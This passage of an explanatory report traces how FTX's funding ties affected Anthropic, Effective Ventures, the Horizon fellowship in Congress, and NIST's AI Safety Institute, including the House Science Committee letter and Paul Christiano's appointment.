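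FTX has owned no part of Anthropic since then, so the company's later growth has benefited the buyers rather than FTX's creditors. Just before Anthropic's stock market debut in November 2026, the buyers stood to share a $35 billion windfall, according to *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall* (Grigera Naón, 2026).

While the estate held the Anthropic shares, the court treated them as an ordinary asset to sell for the creditors. Political use of the tie is easier to see in September 2026, when the conservative commentator Strom (2026), in *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI*, connected the company to both the money and the movement. The same month, Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that allies of President Trump were trying to make Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the face of AI "doomerism",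 a dismissive word for the fear that AI will cause a catastrophe.

Strom is not an official, and the label that Trump's allies chose refers to Amodei's warnings about AI, not to his former investor. The timing also suggests that FTX was not the main cause. The investment had been public for more than four years, and the estate had sold its last shares two years earlier. If the stake had turned Trump's allies against Anthropic, they had little reason to wait until 2026. More likely they opposed the company's position on AI, and the history with Bankman-Fried gave commentators on their side another criticism to make.

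Anthropic cannot distance itself from FTX by giving up money, as the Alignment Research Center did with its grant. FTX's creditors already have the proceeds from its Anthropic shares, and Anthropic owes them nothing. But Bankman-Fried financed the company early on, and its critics can still truthfully say so.

### The Charity Commission's inquiry into Effective Ventures

A British regulator did open a formal investigation of one FTX grantee, Effective Ventures. It consisted of two charities, one British and one American, that housed some of the effective altruism movement's best-known projects, including the Centre for Effective Altruism, the careers service 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income. Effective Ventures was not an AI safety group, but it was closer to Bankman-Fried than any of the three recipients above. One trustee of the British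 charity was also chief executive of the FTX Foundation, and another was an unpaid adviser to the Future Fund.

On November 19, 2022, eight days after the bankruptcy filing, the charity reported itself to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, and said it held £3.3 million and $300,000 from FTX and its affiliates. In early December it said it had excluded the two trustees from discussions and decisions about the bankruptcy. The Commission opened a statutory inquiry on December 19, which gave it the power to demand documents from the charity and from third parties. It wanted to know whether the charity's assets were at risk and how the trustees handled conflicts of interest.

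The Charity Commission announced its investigation of Effective Ventures in January 2023, in *Regulator investigates charity linked to failed cryptocurrency platform*. The regulator saw "no indication of wrongdoing by the trustees at this time". Effective Ventures responded that it made sense for the Commission to look more closely, given the scale of the collapse.

After a 17-month inquiry, the Charity Commission concluded in *Charity Inquiry* (2024) that the trustees had acted "diligently and quickly" once FTX failed. They had set the FTX money apart from the charity's other funds and obtained a defense from the National Crime Agency against later money laundering charges over it. This defense protects people who report a suspicion about money before they deal with it.

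The Commission was more critical of how the charity had been run before the collapse. New trustees did not have to disclose potential conflicts of interest until October 2022, the month before FTX failed, and the charity had not trained anyone to recognize a conflict. Two trustees also served the FTX Foundation, and it was unclear at any given moment which organization they were acting for. The charity had also neglected its financial procedures as its income grew, and it had no dedicated finance team until 2022. But the Commission found no evidence that a conflict over the FTX money had gone unmanaged or that any trustee had acted against the charity's interests. The two trustees who had served both organizations resigned during the inquiry. The Commission gave the charity formal advice and imposed no penalty.

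Part of the inquiry had nothing to do with FTX. In February 2023 the charity reported a safeguarding incident involving a former trustee, which happened before that person joined the board. The charity's own investigation treated the incident as isolated, but the Commission advised it to strengthen its procedures. Someone who knew only that a regulator was investigating a charity linked to FTX could easily have attributed both parts of the inquiry to the fraud.

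Effective Ventures (2024) welcomed the outcome as a finding of no wrongdoing. That was accurate, but the Commission also listed real weaknesses that a more careful charity would have avoided.

The British charity had meanwhile repaid $4,246,503 to the FTX estate, after taking independent legal advice and without the Commission's involvement. Its American counterpart repaid about $22.5 million. Effective Ventures announced in December 2023 that the repayments totaled $26,786,503, the full amount the two charities had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. In return, the estate gave up its claim to about $2.7 million that the American charity had received in 2018 and 2019. The commenter in Habryka's discussion thought the estate would probably have lost on the 2018 payments, which were more than four years old at the bankruptcy and were made when it was less clear that Alameda was insolvent.

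Effective Ventures also hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. The firm held dozens of interviews, read tens of thousands of messages and documents, and found no sign that staff, project leaders or trustees had known of the fraud. Effective Ventures published only that conclusion, because it did not want to reveal confidences or waive legal privilege. It conceded that people might have concerns beyond whether anyone had known of a crime.

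The Commission's findings deserve more weight than the law firm's because the Commission is an independent regulator with legal powers and published its reasons. But its inquiry was narrower, covering how the charity protected its assets and governed itself, not what its leaders knew or should have guessed about Bankman-Fried.

### Whether payment counted for more than association

Recipients of FTX money faced more formal scrutiny than people who only shared Bankman-Fried's beliefs. The FTX estate had a duty to pursue the money, and the Charity Commission had a duty to protect charitable assets. Neither had reason to involve itself with a group that FTX had never paid.

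This scrutiny had little to do with AI, however. In a lawsuit against Bankman-Fried's parents, who had taught law at Stanford University, the estate's lawyers also counted some $5.5 million in gifts to the university, Fortune (2023) reported. Stanford said the gifts were largely for pandemic prevention and research. In November 2023, ProPublica agreed with the estate to return a Bankman-Fried family grant for reporting on biosecurity and pandemic preparedness. The estate's interest in the Center for AI Safety therefore doesn't show that anybody had singled out AI safety.

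Political suspicion tracked FTX funding much less closely. The two nonprofits had documented payments from FTX, but officials seem not to have questioned either payment. Anthropic received by far the most, but it is also one of the most powerful AI companies and has taken public positions on regulation, and either could attract attacks even without its FTX funding.

One reason may be that questions about a payment have definite answers. An official can find out a grant's size, its date and whether the group returned it. The suspicion that a whole field shares Bankman-Fried's outlook is much harder to answer. That suspicion began early. Within days of the collapse, Fortune was connecting the scandal, through effective altruism, to researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, most of whom had received no FTX grant that they could return.

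The evidence consists of court filings, official reports and public statements, so it would miss an official who privately held a payment against a group. If a congressional aide stopped answering emails from an FTX grantee in 2023, there may be no public record of it.

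## The dispute over Horizon's fellows in Congress

Eleven months after FTX failed, a dispute began over AI advisers whom Bankman-Fried had not paid. On October 13, 2023, Politico published Brendan Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. They had come through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a young nonprofit that trains technology experts and helps them find places in government. Bordelon mentioned Bankman-Fried in a single clause, and none of the complaints from the critics he interviewed depended on FTX.

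### How the fellowship works

Congressional offices have small staff budgets, and a good AI engineer can earn far more in industry than a Senate aide does. Offices therefore take on fellows, who work full time for a member or committee while an outside group pays them. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay such salaries in Congress and federal agencies, according to Lazzaro's *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (2023). The practice is common. The U.S. Senate's *Congressional Fellowships and Internships* (2026), a list for job seekers, includes programs for geologists, health specialists and veterans alongside Horizon's.

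Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and executive director, got the idea while recruiting for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank whose main funder was Open Philanthropy. Many people who knew the technology well had no policy experience, which made them risky to hire. It was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. He thought the government was losing good people this way.

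Zwetsloot explained his alternative in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Fellows first train part-time for about ten weeks, mostly online, in how Washington works and how to write for policymakers. They then talk to possible hosts, and a placement goes ahead only if both sides want it. Horizon pays them for one or two years. In 2023 most fellows had a base salary of $105,000 and a stipend for health insurance, while junior fellows, mostly recent graduates, made $70,000.

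The fellow and the host decide what the fellow works on. Zwetsloot's examples included auditing AI tools for equity, technology infrastructure in Africa, and biotechnology research in Russia. One fellow helped run the Department of Health and Human Services' program for free COVID tests and masks. Most fellows had backgrounds in AI or biotechnology.

### Who paid for it

Open Philanthropy started the program itself. Its original call for applicants, *Technology Policy Fellowship*, offered training and a fully funded position in Washington and listed congressional offices among the possible hosts. In January 2022, a month before the FTX Future Fund opened, Open Philanthropy recommended $2,869,940 for the first group. Some of the money went directly to the fellows and some to their host organizations.

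Zwetsloot had never run a nonprofit and had no legal entity to receive grants, so Open Philanthropy incubated the project while he ran it. After one round he set up Horizon as a separate organization, which spent $2.66 million in its first independent year. Open Philanthropy gave it launch grants, and its other supporters included the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation.

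Horizon later received larger sums. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, gave it $11.8 million in 2023, enough to cover more than four years of spending at the 2022 rate. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a compilation of tax filings, lists several gifts from 2024.

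| Year | Source | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Open Philanthropy, for the first fellows | $2,869,940 |
| 2023 | Good Ventures | $11.8 million |
| 2024 | National Philanthropic Trust | $7,527,232 |
| 2024 | Vanguard Charitable | $3,398,603 |
| 2024 | Daffy Charitable Fund | $300,000 |
| 2024 | The Guardian of Angels Foundation | $125,000 |
| 2024 | Giving What We Can USA | $104,741 |

Horizon says its many donors span the ideological spectrum. The 2024 figures are not enough to tell whether this is true. Horizon received $11.2 million through National Philanthropic Trust, Vanguard Charitable and Daffy, which manage donor-advised funds. In such a fund, a person gives money to a charity and later recommends where the charity should send it. The tax filings name the charity but not the person, so the $11.2 million could have come from one donor or from hundreds. Giving What We Can's gift is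 the only 2024 gift in the table with an obvious tie to effective altruism, and it is among the smallest.

### What Politico reported

Bordelon's article came out while the Senate was deciding how to regulate AI. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, was running the Senate's inquiry and had recently begun listening sessions with technology executives. His three chief allies on AI legislation were Martin Heinrich, a Democrat from New Mexico, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. Each of the three had a Horizon fellow working on AI or a closely related subject.

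A fourth fellow came straight from OpenAI to work for Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat who had recently proposed licensing for AI developers. Bordelon also found current or former fellows at the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments, on the staffs of the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee, and at CSET and the RAND Corporation, two research groups with influence on AI policy.

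Bordelon mentioned Bankman-Fried while explaining what Open Philanthropy was. He wrote that it was closely aligned with effective altruism, a movement he said the disgraced founder of FTX had made famous. The description was fair, but it put Bankman-Fried's name next to Open Philanthropy's spending. A hurried reader could easily have concluded that Bankman-Fried had helped pay for the fellows, which Bordelon did not claim.

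Other outlets left Bankman-Fried out when they summarized the story. Lazzaro, writing in Fortune four days later, treated the fellows as another way for Silicon Valley to influence Washington. She compared the operation to the nearly $69 million that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft had spent on federal lobbying in 2022. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative newswire, stressed that Moskovitz and Tuna gave overwhelmingly to Democrats. Neither account mentioned effective altruism. Both objected to a billionaire paying for Senate staff, so the story was evidently damaging even without the FTX connection.

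### Whether the funder had a conflict of interest

Tim Stretton runs the congressional oversight initiative at the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group. He thinks fellows should not work on policies in which their funder has an interest. He called the placements a conflict of interest and described the AI industry as "inserting its staffers into Congress".

Open Philanthropy, a grant maker that sells no AI, had close ties to companies that do. In 2017 it committed $30 million to OpenAI, then purely a nonprofit. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had led a funding round for Asana, Moskovitz's software company. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on Open Philanthropy's grants for AI policy, sat on Anthropic's board, and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. A senator could reasonably want to know this before relying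 on advice from a fellow Open Philanthropy had funded.

It is less clear whether these ties gave Open Philanthropy a reason to favor particular laws. Some critics suspected that strict licensing would protect the leading companies because start-ups would struggle to meet the requirements. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, told Politico that rules for the most powerful models would instead burden companies with vast resources, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and spare smaller firms that build less dangerous systems. But Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had advised the Biden White House on AI, thought any limit on who may work on risky AI would favor the companies already in the lead.

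Both can be right, depending on the law. A rule that applies only to models above a certain size costs a small firm nothing until it tries to build one, but then the firm faces an expense that its established rivals can absorb more easily. Supporters of licensing may accept that disadvantage if they believe the largest models are dangerous, as Open Philanthropy openly did. That belief explains its interest in the subject at least as well as any wish to help Anthropic.

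Levine also denied that Open Philanthropy controlled the fellows. He said Horizon's founders had worked as consultants to Open Philanthropy until they could set up their own organization, and that Open Philanthropy had played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows. Zwetsloot told Politico that the fellowship did not pursue particular policy goals and that Horizon did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. In the Chronicle interview, he added that Horizon's written policy was to refuse money from donors who wanted to use the program to influence specific policy outcomes. As for fellows who came from AI companies, he said some former employees were quite critical of the companies.

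These safeguards would stop a donor from giving fellows orders, but a donor could still influence Congress by choosing which kind of expert to pay for. Open Philanthropy filed its 2022 grant under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" as well as under biosecurity, so it evidently saw the program as a way to reduce those risks. Even if Horizon stayed neutral on every bill, senators could end up with more advisers who knew about dangerous AI than they would have hired themselves.

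But the same is true of other sponsors. A geological society that pays for a fellow presumably hopes that Congress will hear more about geology. If Congress applied Stretton's principle evenly, it would have to end many of these fellowships or keep fellows away from the subjects they know best. A narrower rule might bar fellows from working on bills that would directly benefit their funder. Someone would still have to decide whether reducing the risk of catastrophe counts as a benefit to Open Philanthropy.

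### Whether anyone had disclosed it

David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman from Colorado who had helped lead the House's independent ethics office, objected to the lack of disclosure. His complaint is the easiest to settle because it does not require showing that a fellow changed a bill or that long-term risks deserve less attention.

Horizon listed its fellows on its website, where the Daily Caller News Foundation found that Blumenthal's fellow had worked at OpenAI. In August 2023, two months before Bordelon's article, Horizon also announced on social media that its new fellows were starting work in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro's claim that Open Philanthropy was wielding influence "covertly" therefore went too far.

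But only someone who already knew of Horizon would have looked there. A civil rights group or start-up founder who met one of Heinrich's aides to discuss AI had no particular reason to suspect that a nonprofit was paying the aide, let alone that Open Philanthropy had funded the nonprofit.

*Written Testimony before the Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress* (2021), which a House committee received two years before the dispute, made a proposal that would have helped. It recommended a public, regularly updated register of fellows, with their sponsoring offices and areas of expertise, to help congressional staff find experts among their colleagues. To answer Skaggs, the register would also have to identify who paid each fellow and who funded the organization paying them, because listing only "Horizon Institute for Public Service" would have given the public very little information.

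### Long-term risks and present harms

Other critics worried less about who paid the fellows than about what the fellows would persuade Congress to ignore. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and Venkatasubramanian thought the focus on long-term risk was drawing attention from the harm that AI already does. Raji had helped show that commercial facial analysis software made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Venkatasubramanian compared warnings of an AI takeover to the film *Terminator* and asked what the claims were based on and how likely they were to come true.

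Horizon replied that its fellows held a range of views on AI's dangers. Some evidence supports this. Auditing AI tools for equity is the kind of work Raji wants done, and the Washington Examiner reported that some fellows had published essays against apocalyptic arguments and against heavy regulation. The outlet's general description of the fellows' views came from an unnamed source close to Horizon, who had an obvious reason to stress their variety, but the essays are public and can be checked.

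Raji and Venkatasubramanian could be right about Open Philanthropy's priorities but wrong about the fellows' effect. The fellows drew Congress away from present harms only if senators gave time or votes to something else that they would otherwise have given to rules against bias. Nobody has published evidence that this happened, and Congress had failed for years to pass broad rules on privacy or algorithmic discrimination before Horizon existed. But an office that can get a free expert on only one set of problems will probably hear more about those problems, and that could have an effect that doesn't show up in any vote.

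Horizon also trained specialists in biosecurity, Bankman-Fried's political cause, and in 2023 it ran a workshop on biosecurity careers with Brown University's Pandemic Center. The critics did not criticize those fellows and concentrated on AI, where people already disagreed about which dangers mattered.

### Politico's later reports

Bordelon returned to the subject several times before the end of 2023. The *Catalogue of POLITICO Reports and Other Cited Articles*, a list on the online forum LessWrong, describes the articles as an investigation of nonprofits tied to AI safety and effective altruism and funded mainly by Open Philanthropy. One December article, however, was about fellows without such ties.

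The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which has long sent scientists to work in government, had placed six AI specialists with senators, including Schumer, until the following August. Five had doctorates in AI. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia provided about 35 percent of the program's funding, according to The Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers*.

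Stretton's complaint about industry staffers fits the AAAS program better than it fits Horizon's. Those five companies stood to gain or lose money directly from the rules their fellows would help senators understand, whereas Open Philanthropy's ties to the industry were grants, a board seat and a marriage. The association's long record may have protected it, and the companies paid for only part of the program. But Politico still examined the program, which suggests that outside money in Senate offices was controversial whether or not the donor belonged to an unpopular movement.

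Politico also reported suspicion of effective altruists among Black lawmakers. One likely reason is that biased software in policing, hiring or lending hurts Black Americans now, and a rich, mostly white movement that worries more about human extinction can look indifferent to that harm. Bankman-Fried may have added to the resentment, given Loretta Smith's complaint about the party's support for his candidate in Oregon. But a lawmaker who had spent years on discrimination could have distrusted the movement without thinking about FTX.

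The articles led to no action against Horizon. In December 2023, members of the House Science Committee, which had itself hosted a congressional fellow, protested a possible federal grant to RAND for AI safety research, but their protest was not about the fellows.

### The charge returns in 2025

Two years later the Washington Examiner made much the same case with a new example. In August 2025 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would make chip companies offer their most advanced products to American customers before selling them to certain foreign buyers. Senators then added it to their version of the annual defense bill. Banks had hosted a Horizon fellow, and during the fellowship his office wrote letters with Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, about Nvidia's business in China.

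The newspaper noted that many effective altruists support limits on chip exports to China, and asked Banks's office whether the fellow had helped to shape the bill. The office did not respond. The fellow may well have helped, since drafting is ordinary work for Senate staff. But senators who worry about China have their own reasons to restrict chip sales, and Banks could have wanted a technical adviser because he already planned to act, so the timing does not show whether the fellow prompted the bill.

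There was firmer evidence that other fellows had worked on export controls. In its profile of one, who served with the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Horizon credited her with "supporting export controls". Another had studied them at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that writes the rules. Both then received offers to stay in government. Horizon told the newspaper that it took no policy positions and that a fellow's work was "entirely driven by their host organization".

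How people judge the job offers depends heavily on what they already think of Horizon. The Washington Examiner saw them as a way to turn temporary placements into lasting influence. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile for prospective donors, treats the same pattern as a success and reports that every fellow who had completed the program stayed in policy or public service. Zwetsloot had always said this was the aim, because the government needs its own experts and fellowships are too small to supply them.

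The Washington Examiner put effective altruism in its headline but never mentioned Bankman-Fried or FTX. It linked Horizon to the movement through Moskovitz's money and two senior staff members who had worked at CSET. Jason Matheny, who founded CSET and later led RAND, had also sat on Horizon's advisory board. By then a critic could make the case against Horizon from its funding and staff alone.

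The article also reported that Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. This is hard to reconcile with the picture of a Democratic donor's private network, and a good number of Republicans had accepted the help. However, the total does not show how many fellows arrived after Politico's report or how many offices declined. Republicans also controlled both chambers in 2025, which gave them larger committee staffs and more places for fellows.

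### Whether offices stopped accepting fellows

Neither chamber is known to have changed its rules on outside fellows because of the dispute, opened an inquiry into Horizon, or publicly refused one of its fellows. In January 2026 the U.S. Senate was still advertising the program to job seekers. That summer Horizon was recruiting 2027 fellows to work in agencies, think tanks, and congressional offices and committees, and said they would join a community of more than 100 current and former fellows, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026).

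Horizon also worked with the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank. In August 2026 the two held a three-day workshop in Washington for people considering careers in AI policy. Harvard University's *AI Innovation & Security Policy Workshop* (2026) advertised it to students and alumni. Conservatives who saw Horizon mainly as a relic of Bankman-Fried's circle would probably not have co-hosted its recruiting event.

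Congress continued to accept outside technology fellows. TechCongress, another program that places technologists on Capitol Hill, sent 15 people to House and Senate offices in 2026 to advise on subjects including AI and export controls, according to its *Where They're Serving*. One joined the majority staff of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, where a Horizon fellow had also worked.

Some offices may still have turned Horizon away. A placement requires both sides to agree, so a chief of staff who disliked Open Philanthropy, or who remembered the clause about Bankman-Fried, could choose another applicant without giving a reason. If many had done so, Horizon would have had trouble placing fellows in Congress, but it was still offering congressional placements in its recruitment for 2027.

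## The dispute over safety research at the US standards agency

The record of the Horizon dispute is largely Politico's reporting, because Horizon's critics mostly spoke to reporters. Two disputes at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also left official documents to compare with the press coverage. NIST, a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards, became the home of the US AI Safety Institute in late 2023. The Biden administration created the institute to test advanced AI models and write guidance on their risks. That December, leaders of the House Science Committee complained to NIST about its plans to fund AI safety research. The following spring, the Commerce Secretary appointed Paul Christiano, a researcher with ties to effective altruism, to a senior job at the institute, despite reports that NIST staff objected.

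### The letter from the House Science Committee

President Biden signed his executive order on AI on October 30, 2023. Three days later, NIST staff told the committee's aides that the agency intended to give AI safety grants to two outside groups. A federal agency normally advertises a grant, invites applications and has reviewers compare them. Heather Vaughan, a spokeswoman for the committee's chairman, Frank Lucas, described the briefing in Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* and said NIST apparently planned to skip these steps. She said the lawmakers grew more concerned when NIST did not mention the grants at a public listening session on November 17 or at a briefing for congressional staff on December 11.

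On December 14 Lucas, an Oklahoma Republican, and Zoe Lofgren of California, the committee's senior Democrat, wrote to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio. Four subcommittee leaders also signed: Republicans Mike Collins and Jay Obernolte and Democrats Haley Stevens and Valerie Foushee. They criticized NIST for failing to announce a competitive process and asked for a briefing on how it would award its money.

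The lawmakers also criticized the research that NIST might fund. They wrote that findings in the field were often "self-referential" and had not improved through criticism from outside experts, according to *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), a press release from Foushee's office. They added that AI safety researchers disagreed about the field's scope and definitions, and that outside groups would often "hide behind secrecy" and fail to support their claims. The lawmakers also did not want NIST to fund evaluation methods that lack validity, meaning they don't measure what they are supposed to, according to Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding*. They warned that good tests for large language models could take years to develop and that NIST should not rush.

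Two of the letter's footnotes gave examples of weak evidence. One cited the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction. The other cited a RAND report on the biosecurity risks of advanced AI models. That report had not gone through academic peer review.

In their letter, the six lawmakers objected to the Center for AI Safety's evidence but did not mention effective altruism, FTX or Bankman-Fried. Seven weeks earlier, FTX's new managers had gone to court for information about the millions of dollars the center had received. The lawmakers could have cited that dispute if they had wanted to discredit the center by association.

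The lawmakers' objection to the extinction statement was correct but didn't prove much. The signatories had declared a belief without presenting research, so the statement showed only that many prominent people took the risk seriously. The objection to RAND's report was stronger. Think tanks routinely publish without academic review, and researchers can't always wait for a journal when companies replace the models they study every few months. But NIST's reputation depends on methods that other scientists can check, so the lawmakers had good reason to ask for more than a think tank usually provides.

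A suspicious reader could still have inferred a reference to effective altruism. Both groups in those footnotes had taken money from EA-linked donors, and "self-referential" is a typical criticism of a movement whose members fund and cite one another. But the word also describes most small, young fields, and the complaint about secrecy fits AI companies, which keep their models and data confidential, at least as well as it fits nonprofits.

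### Politico's account of the same letter

Politico reported that RAND was one of the two groups NIST planned to fund. RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy for work on AI and biosecurity, and Politico counted RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, and a senior researcher, Jeff Alstott, among effective altruists. Politico also reported that lawmakers and committee staff were worried about RAND's ties to Open Philanthropy and its growing attention to existential risks, or threats to humanity's survival.

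Politico's claims about RAND and the committee's motives came from two anonymous people, an AI researcher and an AI policy professional at a major technology company. The claims in the letter have very different support.

| Claim | Who stood behind it |
|---|---|
| NIST planned two grants without a competition | Lucas's spokeswoman, by name |
| Much AI safety research lacked evidence and outside review | Six members of Congress, in writing |
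| RAND was one of the two recipients | Two anonymous people outside the committee |
| RAND's link to Open Philanthropy worried the committee | The same two people |

RAND was probably one of the two recipients. The lawmakers had singled out a RAND report, and Vaughan would neither confirm nor deny that RAND was a recipient. NIST's spokesperson also declined to say, and RAND did not respond to questions.

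The claim about motives is weaker. Neither source worked for the committee, so each was at best passing on what a lawmaker or an aide had said. The policy professional also had their own opinions, telling Politico that people who study existential risk don't meet the standards of measurement science. The letter doesn't mention Open Philanthropy, but that doesn't prove the lawmakers were indifferent to it. Congressional aides can be franker with people they trust than in a letter that both parties have to sign, and a complaint about a private donor would have been harder to defend than one about a lack of competition.

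RAND's role in the executive order was another reason to object. Its senior staff had contributed heavily to the order, which gave NIST the work that RAND now stood to be paid for, and that would look bad regardless of who RAND's donors were.

The committee's earlier dealings with RAND are better evidence of FTX's effect. Matheny testified at the committee's hearing on June 22, 2023, where Lucas and Lofgren both made opening statements (House Science Committee, 2023). The fraud had not stopped the committee from seeking his advice seven months after the collapse. Between June and December, RAND helped with the executive order, NIST planned its grants, and Politico published its reports on Open Philanthropy's influence. Any of these is a likelier reason for new distrust of RAND than FTX's bankruptcy in 2022.

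Some of RAND's own employees were also uneasy. *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (2023), a Politico newsletter by Brendan Bordelon, discusses their fear that RAND had become a way of getting the movement's ideas into policy after taking Open Philanthropy's money. They could have raised this concern about a donor's influence on research even if FTX had never existed.

Later coverage blurred the difference between the letter and the anonymous claims. In February 2024 VentureBeat's *Biden appoints AI Safety Institute leaders as NIST funding concerns linger* reported that the lawmakers had said they were particularly concerned about a partnership with RAND. The letter contains no such statement and mentions RAND only as the publisher of a report. Nextgov had covered the letter without mentioning RAND or effective altruism. Someone who read only VentureBeat would have thought that leaders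 of both parties had formally complained about an EA-linked organization.

In September 2024 Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, made that complaint openly in a letter to Matheny demanding documents about RAND's part in the executive order. He cited $16 million from Open Philanthropy and described Tasha McCauley, a RAND researcher who had left OpenAI's board, as an "effective altruism advocate". But he gave much more space to charges that RAND had helped the administration censor social media and that the order protected large AI companies to which RAND had ties. He also wrongly called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of those companies. The letter does not mention Bankman-Fried, even though it is a hostile account of RAND's connections.

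### What NIST did about the letter

NIST confirmed receiving the letter and said it would "respond through the appropriate channels", according to WIRED's *America's Big AI Safety Plan Faces a Budget Crunch*. It told Politico that it was exploring a competitive process for research partnerships and had made no decisions. This was a partial concession, since the lawmakers had asked for a competition. There seems to be no public record of NIST awarding the grant to RAND, or of why it didn't.

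Meanwhile, NIST asked the public how it should carry out the executive order. Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of technology, cited the House letter in its *Response to RFI Related to NIST's Assignments Under the AI Executive Order* (2024). It focused on the letter's scientific concerns rather than those about funding, agreeing that AI safety methods were contested and lacked scientific validity. It urged NIST to build agreement on methods that also protect people's rights.

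The lawmakers soon showed that they did not oppose the institute. In February 2024, ten weeks after the six had criticized NIST's plans, three of them asked for another $10 million to establish it. Stevens and Obernolte led the request and Lofgren joined them, according to *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (2024), a press release from Stevens's office. In March Schumer announced that NIST would receive up to $10 million for the institute. Later that year the committee backed a bill to establish a center for research on the robustness, resilience and safety of AI systems, according to Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI bills pass US House Science, Space, and Technology Committee*.

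FTX explains very little of this episode. The lawmakers didn't mention it, and their complaint about the grants was specific and supported by what NIST had told their staff. They would probably have objected to grants awarded without competition to any two groups. Vaughan would not identify the second recipient, but if it had no ties to effective altruism, there would be even less reason to think the lawmakers were targeting the movement, because they criticized both grants on the same grounds. Open Philanthropy's money may have made some of them more suspicious of RAND, but the evidence for that is two people's account of what others thought.

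### Paul Christiano's appointment

Christiano was a more obvious target for people who distrusted effective altruists. According to Financial News (2026), which cited the Financial Times, he had been involved in the movement in the 2010s, when he shared a house with Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic. He was also well qualified. At OpenAI, he led alignment research and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's comparisons of a model's answers to train it to produce more of the kind they prefer. He then founded the Alignment Research Center and started a project, later the nonprofit METR, to test advanced models independently of their developers.

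In March 2024 VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported that NIST employees and scientists had threatened to resign if the institute hired Christiano. They feared that his association with effective altruism and longtermism would compromise the institute's objectivity. The instruction to hire him reportedly came directly from Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, and one source said the agency had rushed him through the process.

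VentureBeat attributed all this to "at least two" anonymous people with direct knowledge. It did not say whether they worked at NIST, how many employees had threatened to leave, or whether any had made the threat in writing. One source said that nobody had known about the hiring until that day. If so, the threats were a few hours old when VentureBeat published them, and people often don't act on what they say on the first day.

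VentureBeat quoted only one person by name, Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, who defended both sides. He called Christiano "extremely qualified" for the work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers that Biden's order required, but said he understood why NIST's scientists would be apprehensive, because the agency had always done careful measurement and now had to evaluate hypothetical risks. He hoped Raimondo would reconsider if appointments drove out the agency's best scientists. His comments did not confirm that anyone had threatened to resign.

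The following month, an Ars Technica article, excerpted in Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute*, described the staff opposition as "rumors" and the VentureBeat report as "controversial", and traced the story to the same two sources. Some employees very likely did object, since Kaushik thought their worries natural and the reported reasons resemble those in the House letter, but the evidence for an organized revolt is poor.

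The objectors, whoever they were, were right that it mattered who ran the tests. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is the greatest danger will probably look for signs of one first, and an institute with a small budget can't test for everything. But the president had already made much of that choice by ordering NIST to examine the most dangerous capabilities. Replacing Christiano with a scientist who had no ties to the movement would not have changed those instructions, though it might have changed how skeptically the institute interpreted the results.

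Christiano also had a more concrete conflict of interest. He had served on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, and the institute would be testing Anthropic's models. He left the trust when he joined the government. VentureBeat's report did not mention his seat, although it would have been a better reason for concern than his beliefs.

Raimondo named Christiano head of AI safety anyway on April 16, 2024, and appointed four other senior staff, according to Akin's *Commerce Department Announces New Leadership of US AI Safety Institute* (2024), a law firm's summary. She defended them as the best in their fields. Christiano's job was to design and run tests of the most advanced models, especially tests for abilities that could threaten national security, and to advise on reducing the risks, according to NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* (2024). No resignation in protest seems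 to have become public.

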